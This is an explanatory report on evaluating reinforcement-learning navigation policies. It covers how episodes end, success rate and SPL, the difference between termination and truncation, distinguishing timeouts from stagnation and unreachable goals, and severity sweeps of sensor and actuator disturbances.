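# Testing reinforcement-learning navigation policies under disturbances and unreachable goals, and detecting timeouts and stagnation

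## What a navigation test measures and how an episode can end

Robot navigation is the problem of moving a robot to a goal without hitting anything. The classical solution is a chain of hand-built modules that build a map from sensor readings, plan a route on the map, and steer along the route. A navigation policy replaces part or all of that chain with a learned function, usually a neural network, that computes the robot's next action from its observations. Reinforcement learning is one way to learn such a function. The robot tries actions, mostly in simulation, and receives a numerical score after each one. A training algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

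Researchers test the finished policy over many episodes. An episode is one test run, from a start position until the run ends for any reason. The main result they report is nearly always the share of episodes that end at the goal. This share depends heavily on rules that vary from study to study.

### What the policy learns from

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the usual terms. An agent (here the robot and its policy) receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action. A reward function assigns a number to that action in that situation. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The value function gives this expected sum for any starting state.

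Most navigation work also shrinks rewards that lie further in the future. It multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, once for every step of delay:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s.

In *ScanDreamer*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a drone policy with a discount factor γ = 1 − 1/333, twenty actions per second and a reward of 100 for arriving. An arrival 333 steps away, about 17 seconds of flight, therefore adds only about 37 to the current state's value.

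Rewards tend to follow one pattern. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot gets a fixed reward for reaching the goal, a fixed penalty for a collision, and, at all other steps, a small amount proportional to how much closer it has come. In *GaussFly* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a drone gets 10 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision, 0.1 per metre of progress, and −1/5000 for each step of an episode that lasts at most 5,000 steps. A drone that hovers until time runs out therefore loses 1 point before discounting, the same as the penalty for a collision.

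### Tasks and sensors

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) sorts goals into coordinates ("PointGoal"), object types such as a refrigerator ("ObjectGoal") and kinds of area such as a kitchen ("AreaGoal"). A photograph or a sentence can also specify the goal. In the image-goal task of *RoamFlow* (2026), the robot must stop within 1.0 m of where the photograph was taken and face within 30° of the camera's direction.

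These tasks differ in how hard it is for the robot to tell that it has arrived. A robot with good localisation and a goal coordinate can calculate its distance to the goal, while a robot looking for a couch has to find one, recognise it and judge how far away it is.

The common sensors are colour cameras, depth cameras (which measure a distance at each pixel) and lidar (which measures distances with laser beams). In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026) feed their policy lidar scans that cover the full circle out to 10 m. The policy outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. They first trained it to imitate an existing planner, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Other policies choose from a small set of moves, which makes them easier to follow step by step.

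### One episode from start to end

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, tested a wheeled robot in six homes it had never seen. Each episode begins at a random place in the home, and the robot is given the name of an object type, such as "couch". At each step it receives a colour image and a depth image and picks one of four actions: move forward 25 cm, turn left 30°, turn right 30°, or stop. An episode can last at most 500 steps.

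That budget is generous. A robot that only drove forward would cover 125 m, and one that only turned on the spot would complete 41 full rotations. The episode can end in four ways:

- **Correct stop.** The policy selects "stop" with the robot less than 1 m from a couch. Only this ending is a success.
- **Wrong stop.** The policy selects "stop" somewhere else, perhaps in front of an armchair.
- **Collision limit.** The robot collides more than 20 times.
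- **Timeout.** The 500 steps run out before the policy has selected "stop".

In one episode where the goal was a couch, the researchers compared three systems. A modular system with a learned exploration component reached the couch in 84 steps. A classical system, which always heads for the nearest unexplored region, detoured through the kitchen and needed 181 steps. An end-to-end network trained by imitation exceeded the collision limit after 121 steps.

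The explicit stop action goes back to Anderson and colleagues, who objected to tests that end a run as a success once the robot comes close enough to its goal, because the robot may not have recognized the goal. *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection some support, finding that an imitation-trained policy came within 0.25 m of the named object in 76% of episodes but succeeded in 52%. Wrong stops can be just as common as missed ones. In *Dual-Layer Semantic-Spatial Belief Mapping for Aerial Object Goal Navigation* (2026), where a drone searches for objects, 51.03% of episodes ended with a stop, 27.50% at the action budget and 21.48% in a collision. Only 42.36% of the stops were correct, so about 22% of all episodes ended with a correct stop.

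Some tests add a fifth ending. The object-search system in *Decide Before You Move* (2026) searches a list of promising places, and an episode also ends if the system exhausts the list without detecting the object. *FLUX* (2026), which tests a generative policy, ends an episode as "stuck" if the robot moves less than 0.1 m over more than two seconds. Many tests of flying robots have no stop action and end the episode at the first collision.

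| Test | A run succeeds when | Time limit | Other endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervet and colleagues | the policy stops within 1 m | 500 steps | wrong stop; more than 20 collisions |
| *FLUX* | the robot comes within 1.0 m | 120 s | stuck |
| Gao and colleagues | the drone comes within 1 m | 60–150 s, by scene | first collision; leaving the permitted altitudes |
| Zhang and colleagues | the drone reaches the target | 5,000 steps | first collision |

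A success rate from one row says little about how the same policy would score under another.

### Success rate, SPL and collision rate

The success rate is the share of episodes that end at the goal under the test's own rule. The choice of rule can affect this rate more than the policy does. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) covers robots that follow spoken or written directions. Its formula counts an episode as a success if the robot's final position is within a threshold of the goal, typically 3 m, regardless of why the robot was there when the episode ended.

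*How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) reports 50 episodes steered by the language model GPT-6 Astra. Of these, 21 ended with an accepted stop, 18 of them close enough to the goal to succeed. The other 29 used up the action budget, but eight of those happened to finish inside the success region. One of the eight finished 0.68 m from the goal while the model was still issuing commands to move forward. The reported success rate of 52% includes all eight. If success requires a stop, as Anderson and colleagues recommend, the rate is 36%.

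The oracle success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot entered the success region at any point. Subtracting the ordinary success rate from it gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached the region but still failed.

Success rate ignores how long the robot wandered. Anderson and colleagues therefore proposed SPL, success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

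Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path, and pᵢ is the length of the path taken. If the shortest path to the couch is 6 m, a robot that gets there in 7.5 m scores 6/7.5 = 0.8, and one that looks into two other rooms first and travels 15 m scores 6/15 = 0.4. Over these two episodes, the success rate is 100% and SPL is 0.6. A third episode that times out lowers the success rate to 67% and SPL to 0.4. In the real couch episode from Gervet and colleagues, the direct run scored 0.74 and the run through the kitchen scored 0.33.

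SPL has known weaknesses. A policy that succeeds half the time by perfect routes can score the same as one that always succeeds by routes twice as long as necessary. For object search, *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) specifies that the shortest path is measured to the nearest object of the right type, so a robot that starts beside one chair and stops at another across the house succeeds but scores poorly. Liu and colleagues leave SPL out of their main results because taking the shortest path requires knowledge that a searching robot lacks. That choice seems right for unfamiliar homes.

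SPL can miss stagnation because turning on the spot adds nothing to path length. A robot can spin for 200 steps and keep a perfect SPL if it eventually drives straight to the goal. For this reason, *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025), a thesis with tests on a small wheeled robot, counts steps instead of metres. SPL also gives every timeout a zero, however close the robot came to the goal. SoftSPL, one of the measures in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022), gives partial credit by replacing yes-or-no success with progress towards the goal.

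Collision rate has at least three meanings. *RoamFlow* reports the share of episodes with one or more contacts. Van Der Meer and colleagues report the share of episodes that ended because of a collision. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023), a set of recommendations for robots that move among people, uses the average number of collisions per run. A study may also treat collisions differently in training and testing. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) lets a robot continue after collisions during training but counts an evaluation episode as a failure if the robot collides once.

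A failed episode can end in a collision or a timeout, so either rate is misleading without the other. In the first of two sets of scenarios that Van Der Meer and colleagues ran, a classical planner, the dynamic window approach, never collided but timed out in 32.1% of episodes, so it reached the goal in only 67.9%. A plain learned policy collided in 12.8% of episodes and timed out in 0.9%, but it reached the goal more often, in 86.3%.

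### Termination and truncation

Three of the four endings of the couch search result from something that happened in the episode, and the fourth results from a time limit. In *Gymnasium*, a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) call the first kind of ending termination and the second truncation. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a state that ends it, such as arrival or a crash, and is truncated when time runs out even though it could have continued. Gymnasium's TimeLimit wrapper truncates an episode after a fixed number of steps.

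Confusing termination with truncation changes what a policy learns. No reward can follow a termination, so the value of what follows is zero. If the episode was truncated, the learning algorithm should instead use its estimate of the last state's value.

Papers differ on whether a timeout counts as termination. Gao and colleagues write that an episode "terminates" on arrival or collision and is "truncated" at the step limit, whereas Zhang and colleagues list the time limit among the conditions that terminate an episode. The stuck rule in *FLUX* uses a timer but responds to what the robot did, so it belongs with the terminations. A timeout in the strict sense shows only that the robot had not yet arrived, so its arrival time is what statisticians call a censored observation.

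### Three things a timeout can mean

Suppose the couch search ends at step 500. The robot may have been heading toward the couch, three metres away, and would have reached it in another 20 steps. In that case its progress was slow, and a higher step limit would let it finish.

Alternatively, the robot may have been circling the kitchen table since step 150, making no useful progress even though a route to the couch existed. This is stagnation, and extra time helps only if the robot's behaviour changes.

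Another possibility is that someone had closed the living-room door, making the goal unreachable, meaning that no permitted sequence of actions led to it from where the robot stood. Neither more time nor a better policy would have helped. An absent target, such as a couch that has been moved out of the home, produces the same record.

Standard benchmarks mostly rule out the third case, an unreachable goal, in advance. Anderson and colleagues checked every pair of start and goal positions for a navigable path. Gao and colleagues built only scenes with a collision-free route, so every timeout in their tests must have come from slow progress or stagnation. Nearly all of them came from stagnation. AirDreamer, a reinforcement-learning policy they used for comparison, timed out 527 times, and in 482 of those runs the drone circled or flew back and forth over ground it had already covered. NavRL,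 another such policy, which they retrained on their own scenes, timed out 1,055 times, and in 1,006 of those runs the drone hovered in place.

Looping and hovering require different measurements, so the *Principles and Guidelines* list three quantities: timeouts, "stalled time" (how long the speed stays within a given threshold) and "failure to progress" (the distance to the goal has not fallen for a set period). Stalled time detects a hovering drone but not a looping one. Failure to progress can detect both, but if distance is measured in a straight line, it also flags a robot that is correctly driving away from its goal to get around a long wall. Anderson and colleagues recommend geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path the robot can take, which avoids that error but requires a map.

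Many reports do not distinguish between the ways an episode can end. The "hard failure rate" in *Autonomous Embodied Agents* counts both robots that got stuck and robots that exceeded 300 steps. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* scores a success after T steps as 1 − 2T/T_max and any failure as −1, so a robot that reaches the goal on the last permitted step scores the same as one that crashed at the start.

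### Where disturbances enter

Everything so far assumes that the robot sees correctly and moves as commanded. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark for policies under disturbance, classify departures from this ideal by the point at which they enter the control loop. In their notation, one step runs as follows:

1. The world is in state s. The policy receives an altered version, s̃ = D_s(s).
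2. The policy chooses an action a on the basis of s̃.
3. The robot executes an altered version, ã = D_a(a).
4. The world moves to its next state, which depends on s, on ã and on any change to the environment itself.

Sensor noise enters at the first point, for example when a wall is 1.0 m away but the depth camera reports 1.3 m. Lost readings also count as sensor noise. Van Der Meer and colleagues replace random lidar readings with the maximum range, so a lost beam looks like open floor.

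Actuator error enters at the third. If the policy commands 25 cm per step but the wheels move the robot only 20 cm, the greatest distance it can cover in 500 steps falls from 125 m to 100 m. A run that would have succeeded can then time out even though the policy made no bad decisions.

An outside push, such as a gust of wind or a bump from a passer-by, enters at the fourth point. It moves the robot off its intended path even when the sensor reading is correct and the motors carry out the command.

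The categories in this scheme overlap. Gu and colleagues classify changes in friction as environmental, but a slippery floor makes the robot fall short of its command just as a weak motor would. Timing also matters, because a disturbance may change at every step or stay fixed for a whole episode.

How well the robot can correct for a disturbance also depends on where the disturbance enters. After a push or a short step, a clean sensor shows the robot's actual position, so the next action can correct for the error. With a noisy sensor, the robot bases its correction on a false reading. This may partly explain why *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) found learned controllers more tolerant of disturbed actions than of disturbed observations.

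## What theory says about time limits and reachability

Sensor noise and actuator error can delay a robot's arrival or prevent it altogether. The arrival time τ, the number of steps the robot needs to reach the goal under a given policy, captures both effects. If the robot never arrives, whether it crashed, circled forever or faced a locked door, τ = ∞. Starts, goals and disturbances vary between episodes, so τ has a probability distribution.

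### The success rate is one point on a curve

Under a step budget T, an episode succeeds if τ ≤ T. The success rate therefore estimates

F(T) = P(τ ≤ T).

If a policy's actions don't depend on elapsed or remaining time, F never decreases as T grows. It levels off at P(τ < ∞), the share of episodes that would succeed with unlimited time. A benchmark with a 500-step limit reports only F(500).

A toy problem from Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the omission concrete. A car sits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step the driver can wait, which moves the car forward one place with probability 50%, or overtake, which moves it forward with probability 80% but causes a crash with probability 10%. Suppose one policy always waits and another always overtakes. The probabilities above give these success rates:

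| Budget T | Always wait | Always overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.1% | 25.5% |
| 15 steps | 30.4% | 34.6% |
| 20 steps | 74.8% | 34.6% |
| 30 steps | 99.2% | 34.6% |
| no limit | 100% | 34.6% |

The reckless policy ranks first with a time limit of 15 steps, but raising the limit to 20 puts the patient policy 40 points ahead without any change to either policy. At T = 15, every failure of the patient policy is a timeout that would become a success with more time, while almost every failure of the reckless policy is a crash. Estimating the whole curve of success rate against time limit from runs that stop at T requires statistical methods for censored data.

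A policy that knows how much time is left can do better than one that always waits or always overtakes. Pardo and colleagues trained a policy that received the remaining time as an input, and it learned to choose between waiting and overtaking based on that time and the distance to the exit. Because such a policy's behaviour depends on the time limit, its success rate with a 200-step limit can't be calculated from the logs of a 500-step test. *C-Learning* (Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, 2020) proves that an optimal policy of this kind never becomes less likely to reach the goal when it has more time. A suboptimal one can do worse with more time, for instance if it has learned to avoid the goal whenever the limit is long.

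### What a timeout does to learning

Time limits affect training as well as scoring. Many algorithms learn a value function V by bootstrapping. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, they move the estimate for s towards r + γV(s′), or towards r alone if the task itself ends at s′.

Pardo and colleagues analyse what happens when the software treats the time limit as a true ending. The estimated value of a state then moves towards r + γV(s′) on some visits and towards r on others, depending on the elapsed time, which the agent cannot observe. The estimate settles between these two targets and is wrong in both cases.

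They demonstrate this on a grid with two goals. Reaching the top-right cell earns 50 and reaching the bottom-left cell earns 20. Each move has a penalty of 1, staying put has none, and γ is 0.99. An episode starts in a random cell and ends at a goal or after three steps.

From a cell next to the large goal, one move earns 50 − 1 = 49 regardless of the clock. From a cell next to the small goal, it earns 19. In any other cell the agent may have one, two or three steps left. One time in three its move is the last of the episode, and the algorithm sees only the cost of −1. The learned value is therefore

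v(s) = ⅔ (−1 + 0.99 v(s′)) + ⅓ (−1) = −1 + 0.66 v(s′),

where s′ is the best neighbouring cell. Working outwards from the large goal gives 49, 31.3, 19.7, 12.0, 6.9 and 3.6 for cells one to six moves away.

These numbers are wrong in two ways. A cell four moves from the goal has a value of 12, although an agent can't reach the goal from there in a three-step episode. The agent sets off anyway and is penalized for moves that gain it nothing. The values also shrink with distance far too quickly for an agent with unlimited time, for which a cell six moves from the large goal has a value of 41.7.

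The two remedies correct different errors. One gives the agent the remaining time as part of its input. The other, which Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping, continues the value estimate past the cutoff by using r + γV(s′) at timeouts too. For a cell two moves from the small goal and six from the large one, the same arithmetic gives:

| Training method | Route to small goal | Route to large goal | What the agent does |
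|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout as true ending, no clock | 11.5 | 3.6 | heads for the small goal, even with one step left |
| Remaining time as input | 17.8 with at least two steps left | out of reach | heads for the small goal, or stays put with one step left |
| Value continued past the cutoff | 17.8 | 41.7 | heads for the large goal |

If the deadline is real, as when a battery will run out, the policy should receive the remaining time as an input. If the limit exists only so that the simulator can reset, the value estimate should continue past it. In a simulated hopping task, an agent trained in 200-step episodes with value estimates that continued past the limit learned to hop for at least a million steps. An agent given its remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall. Navigation benchmarks don't fit neatly into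 either case, because they impose a deadline that the robot may not have in use. A policy given the benchmark's remaining time might learn to take risks near the last step.

Continuing the value past a time limit does not, in principle, reward a robot for circling. If a policy repeats a k-step loop without earning any reward, the value V of a state on the loop must satisfy V = γᵏV, which holds only when V = 0. However, the learned value can take a long time to reach zero, and Pardo and colleagues warn that the method needs reliable value predictions.

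*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes continuing the value past time limits as standard for algorithms that learn from stored experience, but mistakes persist. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) list mishandled timeouts among three reasons why one such algorithm, soft actor-critic, had lagged behind its main rival on simulated legged robots. Their simulator resets the robot before returning the next observation, so a careless correction for timeouts uses the value of the new episode's first state. They avoid this by storing the last observation before the reset.

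*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets episodes run past their nominal limit. If no reward exceeds r_max, the reward missed by stopping after k extra steps is at most r_max · γᵏ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, it takes 917 extra steps to bring this bound below 0.01.

Evaluations can contain the same confusion. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, uses the term "truncation bias" for the assumption that a timed-out policy would never have reached its goal. In the queue, making that assumption at T = 15 gives the patient policy an eventual success rate of 30%, but the true rate is 100%.

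### The value of a goal

Suppose the only reward is 1 on arrival, after which the episode ends. A robot that arrives after τ steps collects a discounted total of γ^τ, and one that never arrives collects 0. The value of goal g from state s is the average:

V(s, g) = E[γ^τ ; τ < ∞] = Σₜ γᵗ P(τ = t).

The condition after the semicolon means that runs that never arrive count as zero. Rearranging the sum gives V = (1 − γ) Σ_T γ^T F(T), a weighted average of the success rates at every possible budget. Discounting works like a soft time limit and, like a hard limit, it can reverse the ranking of policies. In the queue, γ = 0.99 gives the patient policy a value of 0.84 and the reckless one 0.31. With γ = 0.8, the reckless policy has the higher value, 0.038 against 0.026.

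*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) uses this value to help an agent choose which places to explore. It multiplies the value by a novelty score, so that the agent prefers places that are both rarely visited and within reach. The paper proves that if every policy in a given class has zero probability of ever reaching g from s, then V(s, g) = 0 for all of them, because every run has τ = ∞ and contributes zero. An unreachable place, such as a room behind a locked door, therefore has a combined score of zero regardless of its novelty.

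The theorem does not imply that a value near zero means the goal is unreachable. A value of exactly zero would show that this policy never arrives, though another policy still might. A small positive value is much less informative. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to arrive after 500 steps has a value of 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066. A robot that has a 0.66% chance of arriving immediately, and otherwise never arrives, has the same value. No threshold on V can therefore separate the first robot, which only needs more time, from the second, which is almost certainly stuck.

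High values are more informative. Yang and colleagues prove that

P(τ ≤ n) ≥ V − γⁿ⁺¹,

so with γ = 0.99 a value of 0.5 guarantees at least a 25% chance of arrival within 137 steps. For V = 0.0066 the guarantee can never exceed 0.66%. A low value does rule out a quick arrival: since V ≥ γⁿ P(τ ≤ n), the chance of arriving within 100 steps is at most 1.8%. It leaves open what happens at step 500.

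Learned values add errors of their own. Naderian and colleagues point out that an action that wastes two steps only multiplies the value by γ², which lowers it by about 2% when γ is 0.99. That is a difference of 0.019 for a goal five steps away, but only 0.00013 for one 500 steps away, and a neural network can easily get such a small difference wrong.

The theorem still helps in practice. Yang and colleagues tested their learned version in two grid worlds where they knew exactly which cells the agent could reach. It chose unreachable goals about one-eighth as often as a version guided by novelty alone. It also dropped a goal if the value fell below what it had been when the goal was chosen.

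Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals*, discard a goal as unreachable if its estimated value is below a threshold from every state in a sample of past experience. Using the best state avoids the 500-step problem, because some stored state probably lies close to a reachable goal. However, the test then checks whether the agent can reach the goal from at least one sampled state, rather than from its current one. A robot shut out of a room it visited yesterday would still treat that room as reachable. If the sample contains no arrival at a goal, they keep the goal. That makes sense for exploration, where wrongly discarding a goal may be worse than making a wasted trip.

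### Learning the arrival time itself

Late arrival and unlikely arrival can produce the same value because the value reduces the whole distribution of τ to one number. An estimator can learn the distribution instead.

Naderian and colleagues train a network to estimate C(s, a, g, h), the probability of reaching goal g within h steps after taking action a in state s. The estimate for h steps builds on the one for h − 1 steps from the next state. In their example, the goal is five steps away and a wrong first move wastes two steps. With h = 5, C is 1 for the best action and 0 for the wrong one, so the gap is 1 instead of 0.019.

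*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) formally defines feasibility within a time limit. In this report's notation, a target is feasible within T steps from state s under policy π if P(τ ≤ T) > 0. The definition depends on the policy, so a target that one policy cannot reach may be feasible for another. It is also lenient, since even a 0.66% chance of reaching the target in time is enough.

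Some planners use a learned model to propose intermediate targets. Some of these targets are permanently infeasible because they show situations that cannot exist, such as the world without the agent in it. Others show possible situations that the agent can no longer reach. In one test game, the agent collects a sword and a shield and can never drop either, so once it has the sword, it cannot reach any situation in which it doesn't have it. In robot navigation, a door that has locked behind the robot has the same effect.

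The estimator outputs a histogram of the arrival time τ. After each step, it moves its estimate of τ for the old state towards one plus the estimate for the new state. Reaching the target sets τ to 0, and an episode that ends anywhere else sets it to ∞. Adding up the first T bars gives the probability of arrival within T steps. Because the histogram is finite, its last bar combines late arrivals with no arrival at all. The experiments used 16 bars, so an arrival at step 20 falls into that last bar.

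Training data mattered as much as the design. Goal-reaching agents often learn by hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. An estimator trained only on such examples gets no examples of unreachable targets. Zhao and colleagues therefore drew half of their training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the planner's proposals.

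An estimator can wrongly reject a feasible target, which may push the planner towards a riskier one, or wrongly accept an impossible target, which lets the planner commit to it. In one experiment on 12 × 12 grids, about 3% of proposed targets were permanently infeasible and about 5% were real but out of reach. Adding the new estimator to an existing planner reduced errors on both kinds, led to fewer plans built on such targets, and improved results on unfamiliar grids. Some errors remained, and the grids were small enough for the researchers to compute the right answer, a check that isn't available for a robot in an unfamiliar building.

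### What a map can settle

With a complete and correct map, a flood fill can compute whether a goal is reachable, so there is no need to estimate it. The algorithm divides the floor into small cells and labels each as free or blocked, usually after enlarging the obstacles by the robot's radius. It starts at the robot's cell and marks every free neighbour as reached, then their free neighbours, until it finds no new cells. If the goal has not been reached, no route exists on that grid. *MRPB 1.0* (2020), a benchmark for robot steering methods, uses this kind of expansion to build the map of its simulated office.

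If the fill marks the goal, this shows only that a route exists. The policy may still never find it, and a car-like robot that cannot turn on the spot may be unable to follow it. The result is still useful after a timeout, because a marked goal rules out a blocked route as the cause.

Robots rarely have a complete map. *MRPB 1.0* simulates this by blanking out a 13.0 × 7.7 m rectangle in the middle of the office map.

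*LAMP* (2020), a method for robots that repeat trips through a changing building, labels each connection between areas as open, blocked or unknown. Two flood fills can similarly classify a goal as reachable, unreachable or unknown. The first treats unseen cells as blocked, so a route exists if it reaches the goal. The second treats unseen cells as free, so no route exists if it fails. If only the second reaches the goal, the robot has to explore to find out whether a route exists.

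*Belief-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding under Map Uncertainty* (2026) gives each uncertain cell a probability of being passable, instead of labelling it "unknown". It considers only worlds in which a solution exists, so it does not cover unreachable goals.

All of this assumes that the sensor readings are correct, but a few false obstacles can block every route to a reachable goal. *Sensor-based, time-critical mobility of autonomous robots in cluttered spaces* (2018) warns that stray ultrasonic echoes can build up on a map until the robot treats its target as unreachable. In the reported test, false readings blocked half of the passage, but the robot still got through. In a 2018 forum thread, *global costmap when using AMCL*, a user reports that false walls on the map closed off a whole room and the planner could find no route into it. The suggested fix was to clear the map after a planning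 failure and try again.

Cell size can also determine whether a flood fill reaches the goal. The object-search system *Stubborn* (2022) marks an obstacle wherever the robot bumps into something, without knowing the obstacle's true size. It keeps one map with marks of 25 × 25 cm and another with marks of 15 × 15 cm. In a 90 cm doorway, a mark beside the frame leaves a gap of 65 cm on the first map and 75 cm on the second, so a robot 70 cm wide can plan a route through the doorway only on the second. A failed flood fill therefore proves only that the map has no route to the goal, and the robot should check the map before it gives up.

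### Searches that cannot prove a negative

Flood fill works well for a wheeled robot because it only has to search two dimensions, or three if the robot's heading matters. A robot arm needs one dimension per joint, so the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of joints. In *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2025), checking every cell for a four-joint robot at 36 positions per joint took about 58 minutes.

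Planners for such robots usually sample random positions instead, linking the collision-free ones until a path connects start and goal. Most of these planners are probabilistically complete, meaning that if a path exists, the chance of finding it approaches 100% as time goes on. If no path exists, they can run forever. A planner's timeout, like a policy's, therefore doesn't show whether the goal is reachable. The review *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2023) mentions a partial remedy, which is to estimate the probability that no path exists once the planner has found no useful new sample for some time.

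Proving that a goal is unreachable requires a search for the barrier that separates it from the start. Thomas and colleagues first assume that every position is free, then sample blocked positions only until these form a complete barrier. They have demonstrated the approach on robots with up to seven joints.

Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, prove that no path exists by tracing the surfaces of the obstacles that enclose the start or the goal. Their method took seconds for robots with four joints and under four minutes for robots with five. It also identifies the blocking obstacles, which a robot might then move out of the way. The proof holds only at the chosen resolution, because a coarse tracing can miss a narrow gap.

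## Experiments that apply one disturbance at a time

Researchers measure how much sensor noise or actuator error lowers a particular policy's success rate because they can't predict it from theory. They freeze a trained policy so that it stops learning, then run a fixed set of episodes without any disturbance. They repeat the same episodes with one disturbance at several strengths. If nothing else differs, the disturbance caused the change in success rate.

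### Severity sweeps and paired runs

A severity sweep runs the same test at several disturbance strengths, which is necessary because damage rarely grows in proportion to the disturbance. In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) pushed simulated robots steadily in one direction while the robots tried to follow a person. One model, LightNav-0, succeeded in 90.6% of undisturbed episodes in one set of buildings. Pushes of 3, 4.5, 6 and 9 cm per step lowered this to 85.4%, 81.6%, 69.8% and 40.1%. The first 3 cm lowered success by about 5 points and the last 3 cm by about 30, so a test at the lowest strength alone would have made the model look almost immune.

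Repeating the same episodes makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 500 clean episodes and 74% of 500 disturbed ones. If the two sets contain different episodes, some of the 6-point gap may come from one set being harder, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points. With paired runs, only the episodes whose outcome changed matter. Let b be the number that succeeded clean and failed disturbed, and c the number that did the reverse. Then

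change in success rate = (c − b)/N,

and the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N. If the disturbance spoiled 30 episodes and rescued none, the standard error is 1.1 points. If it spoiled 90 and rescued 60, the gap is the same but the standard error is 2.4 points, and pairing has gained little.

Pairing episodes across models requires controlling the disturbances as well as the start and the goal. Zlotnikov and colleagues computed each episode's random pushes from its identifier, so every model received the same pushes in a given episode.

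Zlotnikov and colleagues also found that the simulated people walked differently depending on which episodes had run before. For the tests that depended on exact timing, they reset the random number generators at the start of every episode. Repeating a clean run then changed the success rate by less than one point. A simulator bug sometimes moved a robot several metres instantly, so they dropped each affected episode from both the clean and the disturbed runs.

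The two runs of a pair share only their starting conditions. After the first push, the robot sees different views and may meet the person at a different spot, so some outcomes change by luck. A disturbance can therefore "rescue" an episode that would have failed without it.

Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026), in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, extended the pairing to comparisons between models by testing each one on the same 500 random obstacle layouts. They trained their policies to imitate a classical planner. With familiar surface textures, a network called EfficientNet reached the goal in 85.2% of episodes and averaged 8.3 collisions per episode. With unfamiliar textures, it never reached the goal, but its average fell to 4.9 collisions. This is another collision rate that misleads on its own, because a robot that stalls has fewer chances to hit anything.

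### Formulas for common disturbances

The simplest model of a noisy range sensor adds a random error to each distance reading rᵢ:

r̃ᵢ = rᵢ + εᵢ, with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²),

a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) sets the noise at 5%, 10% and 15% of the signal range. For a lidar that sees 10 m, 5% means a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A wall 1 m away then appears anywhere from 0 to 2 m away in about 95% of readings.

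Other tests multiply the reading by a random factor:

d̃ = d · ε, with ε drawn from N(1, σ²).

At σ = 0.05, the wall 1 m away now has a typical error of only 5 cm. The error from "5% noise" can therefore differ tenfold at close range, where errors matter most for collisions. *Embodied-Navigator* (2026), a system built on a vision-language model, applies the multiplicative form to the depth of the image point it has chosen to drive to. Its success rate fell from 66.2% to 65.3% at σ = 0.1, and by 2.8 points at σ = 0.2. The test moved any waypoint that landed in a blocked area to the nearest free spot, so the robot avoided the worst consequences of a wrong depth.

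Dropout removes readings altogether:

r̃ᵢ = r_max with probability q, and rᵢ otherwise.

For a camera, the usual equivalent is a black frame. The share of lost frames doesn't fully describe this disturbance, because one long gap differs from many short ones. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi's own model, which combines cameras with lidar, succeeded in 96.6% of episodes with full vision, 89.6% when the cameras alternated between two seconds on and two seconds off, and 64.6% when they stayed off throughout.

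Actuator error can likewise be fresh at every step or persist. *RobustVLA* (2025), a study of robots controlled by vision-language-action models, includes random jitter, a constant bias that imitates wear or poor calibration, and sudden shocks. For mobile robots, Zlotnikov and colleagues define a steady push, which they call a current, as a displacement after every step:

Δp = s · v₀ · (cos θ, sin θ).

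Here v₀ is 6 cm, s sets the severity, and the direction θ stays fixed for the whole episode. Their gust varies over time. Along each horizontal axis, the push at step k is

xₖ = a · xₖ₋₁ + σ√(1 − a²) · ξₖ,

where ξₖ is a fresh random number from N(0, 1), a = e^(−1/4) ≈ 0.78, and σ = s · v₀/√2. Each push keeps 78% of the previous one and adds a new random part. The square root keeps the typical size constant, so current and gust move the robot equally far in a typical single step.

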